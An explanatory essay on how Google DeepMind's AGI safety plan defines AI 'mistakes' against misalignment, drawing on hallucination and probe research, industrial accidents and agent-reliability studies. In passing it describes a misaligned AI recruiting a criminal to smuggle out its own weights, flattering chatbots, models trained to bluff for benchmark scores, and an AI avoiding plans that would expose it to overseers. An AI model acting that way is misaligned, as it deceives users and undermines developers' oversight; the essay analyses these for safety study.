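# Mistakes as a risk area in Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety

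## What counts as a mistake, and how it differs from misalignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (April 2025) describe how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind hopes to keep such systems from doing catastrophic damage. They divide the ways AI can do harm into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes are cases where the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. They spend about two pages on mistakes and then set them aside, mainly because they expect ordinary safety engineering to be enough to handle them.

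Google DeepMind's plan concerns severe harm, meaning an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal self-driving car crash falls below that threshold, because cars with human drivers crash fatally all the time. The permanent destruction of humanity is above it, and Google DeepMind leaves society to decide which harms in between count as severe. With lesser harms, a developer can release a product, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Severe harm is too serious to handle that way, so Google DeepMind argues for taking precautions in advance.

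Shah and colleagues group risks into four areas by which countermeasures work, rather than by subject matter such as cyberattacks or pandemics. Which countermeasures work depends largely on who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI to do harm that the developer does not want. In misalignment, the AI itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Mistakes involve no adversary, and the difficulty comes from the complexity of the world. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help smuggle its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of the laboratory, which is both misuse and misalignment.

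### One burnt-out power line

Under Shah and colleagues' full definition, a harmful output is a mistake if the AI did not know that it would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. That lack of knowledge separates mistakes from misalignment. The harm must also come from a sequence of outputs short enough that the surrounding society stays roughly constant while the AI produces them; slower harms are classed as structural risks. The user must not have asked for the harm or intended it, since that would be misuse.

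Google DeepMind's example is an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) that runs a power grid. The agent doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance and overloads it. The line burns out, causing a power cut.

The same power cut would fall under a different risk area if the facts were slightly different. If a disgruntled operator orders the agent to overload the line, that is misuse. If the agent has learned in training that cheap electricity scores well, and it sends current down a line that its records list as weak, that is misalignment. The harm is structural if a dozen utilities each run an agent that respects its own limits, but years of price competition use up the region's spare capacity until the line fails on a hot afternoon. Replacing one agent would not have prevented that failure.

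An outside observer could not tell the mistaken agent from the misaligned one, because both send the same command to the same power line and cause the same blackout. They differ only in what they knew, so the definition needs an account of what it means for a neural network to know something.

### What it means for an AI to know

Shah and colleagues use a deliberately broad definition of misalignment, under which an AI's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in the process that trained it. The AI need not be able to put the factor into words. The factor counts if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict it. By the same standard, a person's unconscious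 biases would count as intrinsic reasons.

Extrinsic reasons for a mistake come from the AI's circumstances. For example, an AI might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because nobody told the AI about the funeral.

This broad notion of knowledge has some odd results. A loan-scoring system that turns down too many minority applicants counts as misaligned, although it has no plan and conceals nothing. So does a chatbot that flatters its users; in one experiment they cite, the model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. They even include a trading system that training has led to "honestly believe" that its frauds are legitimate. DeepMind's public announcement of the plan, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), separated mistakes from misalignment differently.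 It called the third area "accidents" and described misalignment as an AI pursuing a goal different from human intentions. The loan-scoring system has no obvious goal of that kind, so by that wording its bias looks more like an accident.

Under the broad definition, an examiner with good enough tools could assess misalignment from the model alone, at least for given inputs, because the reasons for it are in the model. To find mistakes, an examiner must also look at where the system is used and what information reaches it there. Someone could study the joking AI for years, for example, without learning about the funeral.

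The same asymmetry limits oversight. Shah and colleagues' main hope against misalignment is informed oversight, in which the judge of an output knows everything the AI knew when producing it and endorses only outputs that deserve it. If an AI proposes a plan that it knows has a harmful side effect, an informed overseer also knows about the side effect and rejects the plan. But suppose the AI designs a new compound without knowing that it will behave like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Sharing all the AI's knowledge with the overseer would not reveal the danger.

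On this limit, the DeepMind plan cites John Wentworth's blog post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022). Wentworth worried that overseers of a much cleverer AI would not know which questions to ask, and that the AI could do enormous damage without ever having to think about deceiving them. Rohin Shah, later the plan's lead author, doubted this for an AI on computers that people watch and can switch off. He argued that such an AI would have to reject easy plans that would expose it, like asking for more resources, and that rejecting them for that reason already amounts to thinking about deception.

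A commenter there, leogao, made a distinction that the DeepMind definition could use. An AI may foresee some side effects and ignore them, and fail to foresee others. The unforeseen ones range from harms it could have worked out but negligently didn't to harms that no amount of care would have caught. The unforeseeable harms are clearly mistakes, but the negligent ones are harder to classify. Suppose the maintenance notice was in the grid agent's files but the agent never opened it. The agent could "in principle" have predicted the burnt-out line, which makes the reason intrinsic and the blackout misalignment. Yet when it acted, its activations might have held no trace of the danger for a probe to find.

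### How mistakes arise

Shah and colleagues trace mistakes to a lack of capability or information. Missing information matters more as AI systems begin to act on the world. For example, doctors and nurses often share key facts in conversation, so an AI that sees only the digital record may miss them and choose the wrong treatment.

Splitting up a task can have the same effect. In methods such as Tree of Thoughts, a model breaks a problem into smaller ones and works on them separately. While working on a sub-problem, the AI may lose track of the goals and constraints of the whole task. When it combines the partial answers, it may not know how they were produced and may use them wrongly. Google DeepMind compares this to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when upper management did not take engineers' low-level concerns seriously enough.

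In the *Challenger* disaster, the information was inside the organisation all along. The same is true of an AI system whose sub-agents fail to pass on a warning. If the sub-agents are counted as one system, that system knew about the danger, even though the part that acted did not. The definition does not settle whether to count them together or separately.

Lack of capability raises a similar difficulty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and reached the right answer, 1. The wrong count would ordinarily be called a mistake, but it comes entirely from the model and not from missing context. The definition also places the source of misalignment in the model.

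### Glue on pizza

Shah and colleagues' everyday example of a mistake has the same problem. In 2024, AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Google's post-mortem, *AI Overviews*, traced advice of this kind to sarcastic forum posts. Another summary answered "How many rocks should I eat?" using a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website.

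The rocks case resembles the funeral, since the article appeared without the context that marked it as satire and almost nobody had written seriously about the question. The glue case is harder to classify. Missing a joke on a page is a failure of the model, and it is quite possible that a probe would have found an internal signal that the post was a joke, or that people should not eat glue. If so, the advice to put glue on pizza was misalignment.

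Google repaired the system around the model. It improved detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and user-generated content, and stopped showing summaries for some queries where they had not helped. These are typical remedies for mistakes. Since the four risk areas are supposed to group harms by remedy, this is a decent argument for keeping the pizza example under mistakes, where Shah and colleagues put it, whatever a probe might show. But their formal test depends on what the AI knew, not on what fixed the problem.

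### Invented facts

Hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce, are much harder to classify as either mistakes or misalignment. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Part of the cause is missing information, and that part looks like a mistake. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and many appear rarely or never in its training text. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary facts like these, a model's error rate after its first round of training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

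But a model that lacks a fact can still say "I don't know", and they argue that common tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with 10% confidence then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer held with confidence *p* then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, each error loses nine points, so the guess with 10% confidence loses eight points on average.

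If they are right, the false birthday has an extrinsic cause, the missing fact, and an intrinsic one, the trained habit of bluffing. Shah and colleagues list faulty training inputs, such as a bad reward, among the intrinsic reasons. Since the bluff has an intrinsic cause and no designer would endorse it, it is misalignment by their definition.

The probe test often gives the same result. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes to tell the invented ones from the real ones. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple linear probe rated a random invented item as more suspicious than a random genuine one 87% of the time, where chance is 50%. The signal is strong, although the labels were imperfect (a human checker agreed with 84%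 of a sample of 50).

The meaning of this signal is less clear. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of false answer by blocking the flow of information from the subject of a question to the model's answer and measuring how much the output changed. In the first kind, the model has almost no information about the subject and makes up something plausible. In the second, a strong but misleading association drives the answer, as when a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago gives it as his birthplace. On a Llama model, detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the first kind but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the second, at worst no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something and reveal little about whether the answer is true. A probe may therefore show that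 a model has nothing to recall without showing that it knows its answer is false.

Probes also depend on their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors did little better than chance on data unlike their training data. Obeso and colleagues, however, trained probes that carried over to wrong answers in mathematics and to the output of other models. A failed probe proves little about what a model knows. The definition depends only on whether somebody *could* train a successful one, so researchers with better tools might reclassify a mistake as misalignment.

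Evidence also suggests that models often hold the facts they get wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33% without step-by-step thinking. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents an extreme case in which a model perfectly knows an answer internally but hardly ever produces it, even over many attempts. In leogao's scheme, these are negligent errors because the system could have got the answer right.

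By a rough estimate, the broad definition, taken literally, counts most plain factual errors as misalignment. In the frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested, failures to recall a stored fact outnumbered missing facts by at least five to one. Of the 8,787 false answers that Cheang and colleagues collected from a small Llama model, 84% were of the readily detectable kind, though the share falls to roughly 70% for the most popular subjects. A strict reader could count even more errors as misalignment, because a misleading association is itself a product of training, and so an intrinsic reason for the error, whether or not a probe can detect it. Both studies used quiz questions, which don't depend on context, so they don't measure how often an agent at work fails because it lacks context.

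Only a smaller and stranger group of cases still clearly counts as mistakes: the funeral, the words spoken on the ward, the unforeseen compound, and the line that no record marked as weak. Shah and colleagues' judgement that mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm applies to this group, not to everything that a user would call an AI mistake.

### Whose fault it is

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the four areas as a "taxonomy of fault". Misuse is the user's fault, misalignment is the AI's fault on purpose, a mistake is the AI's fault by accident, and structural risks are nobody's fault in particular. He thought the list was nearly complete if each area is defined broadly, and saw more danger in defining them too narrowly. But he also warned that fault is a poor guide to causes. The pizza example supports this warning, since people blamed the AI but much of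 the repair was to the search system around it.

He noticed a gap where a person hands over more and more decisions to an AI and slowly loses the ability to run their own life, without any single act of misuse, misalignment or error. DeepMind classifies gradual loss of control as a structural risk, a category that fits a whole society better than one person.

The other gap is human error, when the AI does exactly what the user asked but the user was wrong. Mowshowitz suggested that a prominent example may have occurred on 2 April 2025, apparently referring to the tariffs the US government announced that day. He proposes widening the third area to include human mistakes as well as the AI's.

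Read literally, the definition leaves a smaller gap than he claims. Suppose a grid operator enters the wrong capacity for a power line, and the agent trusts the figure and burns the line out, causing a blackout. This already qualifies as a mistake, because the operator intended no harm and the agent did not know it would cause any. If the agent had sensor readings that contradicted the operator, it could have predicted the harm, and the case moves closer to misalignment even though the agent did as it was told. The definition does not account for the operator's role. It classifies the blackout by what the agent knew, although the cheapest way to prevent another may be to have a second person check the figure.

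## The argument from human error and safety engineering

Having a second person check a figure is ordinary safety engineering. The term covers the practices, such as testing, backup systems and hazard analysis, that keep aircraft, power stations and factories from causing accidents. The case that Shah and colleagues make for relying on these practices with AI has five steps:

1. A mistake involves no adversary, so nobody is searching for the system's weak points.
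2. Without an adversary, safety engineering reduces risk drastically. It has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
3. It should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.
4. Where people do expect adversaries, they build defences against deliberate attack, and those defences should stop accidents as well.
5. Severe harm from AI mistakes is therefore much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

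Google DeepMind concedes that human mistakes have rarely caused severe harm partly because it takes a lot of damage to count as severe. It recommends four ways to lower the risk from AI mistakes further: making AI more capable, not using it where the stakes are extreme, checking its actions with a separate system before they take effect, and releasing it in stages.

The conclusion ranks the risks without quantifying any of them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Shah said that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not what he expects by default, speaking for himself rather than for Google DeepMind. If severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than catastrophic misalignment, safety engineering has to be very dependable.

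### Why an adversary matters

Suppose that one input in 10 million makes an AI system produce a harmful output, and that the system handles 10,000 inputs a day. If the inputs arrive at random, the system will produce a harmful output about once every 1,000 days. With an independent check that catches 99% of harmful outputs, one will get through on average every 100,000 days, or about 270 years.

An attacker with an account can try thousands of inputs, keep the ones that nearly work and vary them, rather than wait for an error to occur by chance. The check catches 99% of chance errors, but the attacker is looking for the other 1% and can reuse any input that gets through right away.

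Much depends on volume. At the same rates, a system that handles a billion inputs a day would hit the flaw 100 times a day, and about one of those errors would get past the check. For a chatbot this might mean one dangerous answer a day, which is bad but not a threat to humanity. The chatbot avoids severe harm mainly because hardly any of its inputs are connected to something that could cause it, and less because errors are rare. The calculation also assumes that the check doesn't share the system's blind spots.

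Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning about adversaries, but he would trust ordinary practices of every kind, not only the engineering practices that Google DeepMind trusts. He argues that when there is no intelligent opponent, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to fix mistakes like any other problem. If a second AI causes the first to make a mistake, he counts that as a structural risk.

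The claim that defences against attackers also stop accidents is weaker. Many such defences work by distinguishing attackers from authorised users, and the person who makes a mistake is usually authorised. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the whole state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile because, by his own account, he mistook a drill for a real attack. Password protection did not help, because he was allowed to be logged in. Several of Shah and colleagues' measures against misuse have the same limit. Vetting users and training models to refuse harmful requests would not stop a vetted operator's agent from accidentally burning out a power line, but a circuit breaker would, because it trips at a set current regardless of intent.

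### What the record of human error shows

In December 1984 water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas drifted over the city at night. Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,800 to more than 15,000. The company blamed a saboteur, while other investigators blamed water from routine pipe-washing. Whatever the cause, the plant's safety systems were mostly out of action. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that kept the tank cool, the flare tower for burning escaping gas was awaiting repair, and the scrubber could not have neutralised so much gas.

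Nuclear warning systems have come closer to a global disaster. On 3 June 1980, displays at American command posts showed constantly changing numbers of incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers grew suspicious because the numbers made no sense and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to a faulty 46-cent computer chip. The warning centre constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the format of a real alert, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

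In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches after mistaking sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The safeguard was largely his judgement, whereas in 1980 it had been a comparison between independent sensors, which is good safety engineering.

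In 1977, a strain of influenza that had stopped circulating two decades earlier returned almost unchanged, which suggests that it had been stored in a freezer. Researchers commonly attribute its return to a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial that went wrong, and a common estimate puts the deaths at 700,000. If that many deaths count as severe harm, human error has probably already caused it.

No accident has started a nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, but the risk could still have been substantial. If it were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without such a war would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44%, so the record hardly counts against a risk of that size. Even at 3.6% a year, the chance would be about 5%. The absence of an accident that killed everyone is especially weak evidence, because nobody would be left to record one.

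People make enormous numbers of errors every day in offices, kitchens and factories, and none of these has led to a global catastrophe. History therefore supports Shah and colleagues in ordinary settings, but it gives them much less support in the few settings where a single error might be enough to cause a catastrophe, because people have had so few years to observe those settings.

### Leveson and Perrow

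Shah and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to support their confidence in safety engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control of a whole system, including its managers and regulators, rather than mainly to broken parts or careless people. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software probably treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software each worked as specified, but nobody had designed them to work together.

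Leveson also points out that any controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the thing it controls, and that accidents often happen when the model no longer matches reality. The grid agent whose model omits a weak power line has this problem. On her approach, a smarter agent would be only part of the remedy. The line would also need a temperature sensor, and the maintenance crew would need a reliable way to report what it finds.

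The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. The 1980 false alarm fits this account well, since the test messages were a safety measure and the chip corrupted the zeros in them.

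Leveson and three colleagues replied in 2009 that Perrow had focused too much on backups and too little on other kinds of engineering. Designers can remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. For example, storing only a little methyl isocyanate at a plant makes a 40-tonne release impossible.

Leveson is probably right about what good design could achieve, but Bhopal shows how far practice can fall short of it. Her work therefore supports a conditional version of Google DeepMind's argument, that mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm as long as people keep the whole system under control. Perrow's advice is also closer to Google DeepMind's than his pessimism suggests. He wanted to tolerate and improve most risky industries, restrict genetic engineering, and abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Shah and colleagues are generally optimistic, but they likewise make exceptions for dangerous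 scientific research and the military.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside take accidents more seriously in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They count failures inside the organisations that build AI as one of four main sources of catastrophe. Rockets and reactors failed even though engineers had a solid theory of how they worked, and they worry that nobody has such a theory for neural networks. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers tidying up some code accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, and overnight a language model learned to write sexually explicit text instead of helpful answers.

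Part of this disagreement comes from how each group classifies errors. Under its definition, Google DeepMind treats the outcome of a faulty reward as misalignment, even though it began with a human error, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as an accident. The claim that mistakes rarely cause severe harm therefore doesn't cover developers' errors in training, which may be among the more dangerous ones.

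### Whether AI errs as people do

Many existing safeguards are designed for the kinds of mistakes people make. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the examples of casinos rotating dealers because attention fades and hospital staff counting surgical instruments after an operation. Human errors tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, increase with tiredness, and come with some awareness of ignorance. The paper describes language models as making errors at seemingly random points and with full confidence, so that a model might be as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to make a mistake in calculus.

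If Schneier and Sanders are right, examining an AI the way we examine people is risky. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease almost certainly knows where the heart is, so examiners don't need to ask. With an AI, success on hard questions would not guarantee success on easy ones. Schneier and Sanders say that a business that wants advice from a model has to make sure the model won't forget what money is.

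They concede that some of this strange behaviour is more human than it looks. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as pollsters find it does with people. Models also favour familiar names and lose track of the middle of long documents. Some checks also work better on models than on people. A user can ask a model the same question 20 times in slightly different words and compare the answers, whereas a person would soon lose patience.

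Safety engineers have always dealt with hardware faults as well as human error. Valves stick and chips turn zeros into twos, without warning signs such as fatigue or an admission of ignorance. If an AI's errors are random, asking again will expose many of them. Testing will find errors that are systematic and common. The hardest case is an error that the AI repeats every time on an input so unusual that no test includes it.

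The analogy between human and AI mistakes therefore supports applying safety engineering to AI, but not reusing every existing safeguard. A human reviewer who skims easy items to concentrate on hard ones may miss the errors of a system that fails on easy items. Schneier and Sanders recommend designing new checks and confining AI to decisions that suit its actual abilities, taking into account the consequences of error.

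### Inventing something dangerous by accident

Shah and colleagues make an exception for scientific research, where an AI might develop a harmful technology without realising the harm. Human scientists have made errors of this kind. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, because they assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. The lithium-7 did react, and the bomb released the energy of about 15 million tonnes. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

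Google DeepMind's example is mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. According to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, and most antibiotics would not work on it. It could spread through people, animals, plants and the wider environment.

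Nobody has created mirror life. In February 2026 the WHO said the ability to create it was at least a decade away, and Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimated 10 to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. But the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in *Mirror Life* that laboratories have already built some of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The board expects further progress to lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try.

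Human scientists were already heading towards this mistake. They had discussed the dangers informally for decades, but nobody made a thorough assessment until December 2024, when 38 of them published a warning in the journal *Science*. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported that one of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had earlier worked towards mirror cells.

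An AI could follow the same path for good reasons. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body, which makes them promising drugs, and mirror bacteria could in theory manufacture them. An AI looking for a cheaper way to make such a drug might propose the bacterium as a sensible way to do so. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) describes how scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, although her concern is weapons made deliberately.

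Much of safety engineering works poorly for mirror organisms. Testing and staged release depend on early failures being small, but the first escape of a self-replicating organism could be irreversible. The 2024 group advised against creating mirror organisms even with built-in containment. So far, protection has come from specialists in many fields who thought through the danger before anyone could build one.

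Their warning also changes how the definition applies. An AI that has learned from the 2024 papers could predict the harm, so going ahead anyway would be misalignment in Google DeepMind's broad sense. The remaining true mistakes would come from dangers that nobody has written about yet, which are the hardest to guard against. The DeepMind plan acknowledges some of this gap. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a stronger plan would cover AI scientists who develop "new offense-dominant technologies", which favour attack over defence.

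### Keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings

Shah and colleagues also make an exception for military use, where the stakes are extreme and rivalry may push states to deploy AI despite the risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are fairly optimistic about preventing accidents. They give the main responsibility for this to the companies that develop and deploy AI, and expect established methods, such as fail-safes and tight limits on what a system may do, to help. But they leave military AI out of their analysis because of its secrecy and unusual dynamics, so their optimism doesn't extend to the case that worries Google DeepMind.

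Google DeepMind's most direct remedy for mistakes is to ban AI from settings where a handful of actions could cause severe harm without an adversary. Shah and colleagues argue that societies could simply do this because there are few such settings. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the plan, also emphasized the choice of setting in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. She described accidents as cases where people give an AI power over "really consequential things" and it accidentally causes a bad outcome.

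The rivalry that makes military AI dangerous also makes it hard to agree on a ban. As an example of avoidance, Shah and colleagues cite the leaders of the United States and China, who in 2024 affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and did not create a treaty with inspections. After the two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

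Negotiations among a larger group of countries went little better. Pearl (2026) reported in *U.N.-Sponsored Talks on Killer Robots Rules Achieve No Result* that a conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva, also in November 2026, ended without binding rules. The participants agreed only to keep talking through 2028.

Even under a binding rule that leaves launch decisions to humans, a president could act on an AI's mistake if AI systems sort and summarise the satellite data. In 1983 Petrov was in control, and the error was in the warning he received. He had reason to doubt it because it showed only five missiles, which was implausibly few for an attack. A false alarm that showed 500 would have been harder to dismiss.

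## Experiments on whether more capable models make fewer mistakes

Experiments that compare weaker and stronger models only partly support the idea that making AI more capable reduces its mistakes. Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes come partly from a lack of capability, just as a better satellite system would not have mistaken sunlight for rocket exhaust in 1983. They therefore see improving capability as a major part of reducing mistakes. This remedy is attractive because AI companies are already trying to make AI more capable.

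### Fewer failures, but erratic ones

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

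Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished.

The researchers drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated attempts, and robustness means coping with faults and changes in wording. Predictability means that an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that the agent breaks few rules and does little damage when it breaks one.

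Their measure of outcome consistency starts with *p*, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent grants a refund correctly in three attempts out of five, *p* is 0.6 and the score is only 0.04. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest therefore scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five on every task scores 0.04, although both are 60% accurate. (An earlier draft misstated this calculation, and the final version corrects it.)

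Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and small models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, which makes their attempts vary more. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently.

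Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 70% confidence every time, which gives no warning of any particular failure. Such a warning requires discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence on tasks the agent gets right than on those it gets wrong. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. It is more useful than calibration for preventing mistakes, because an agent that can recognize its bad work can pass it to a person.

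Recent models also broke markedly fewer safety rules, such as verifying a customer's identity. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still have a good average. A language model judged the violations, so some of the judgements may be wrong.

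These results are consistent with the claim that capability reduces mistakes. A model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy makes a tenth as many errors, even if the remaining ones are as erratic as before. The reliability metrics are designed to exclude this kind of gain because they measure how models fail, not how often. The experiment shows that capability has done much less to make the remaining failures predictable than to reduce their number. Safety engineers can keep an agent away from a task it always fails, but they have more trouble with one it fails now and then.

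Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still matters as models become more capable, because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep setting harder tasks. They accept that it would be redundant for a perfect model, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the newest, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

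How accurate an agent needs to be depends on its job. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its unreliability stops mattering. They doubted that agents based on language models were on course to reach this. They noted that a straight-line projection of their own data would reach full reliability in three years, but they distrusted it because they expected each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

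### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. It uses the standard statistical result that error equals bias squared plus variance. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

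Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts and a model estimates its capacity many times. If the model always answers 110, its squared error is 100, all of it from bias. If it answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the average squared error is still 100, but the average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance. If it answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half, the average squared error is 200, half from bias and half from variance, so error-incoherence is 50%.

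Hägele and colleagues measured this on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually sampling at least 30 responses per question. They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

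Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but substantially more incoherent. Even so, confusion may have made those attempts longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

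As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Another experiment trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to follow the steps reliably.

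Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so 32 answers left about a thirty-second of it, but bias did not change. In the power-line example, averaging many answers of 100 and 120 gives a steady 110, which is still wrong. Averaging is also harder to use once an agent acts on the world, because an action that burns out a power line can't be undone and tried again.

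Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, accidents deserve more attention, relative to misalignment, than Google DeepMind's ranking gives them.

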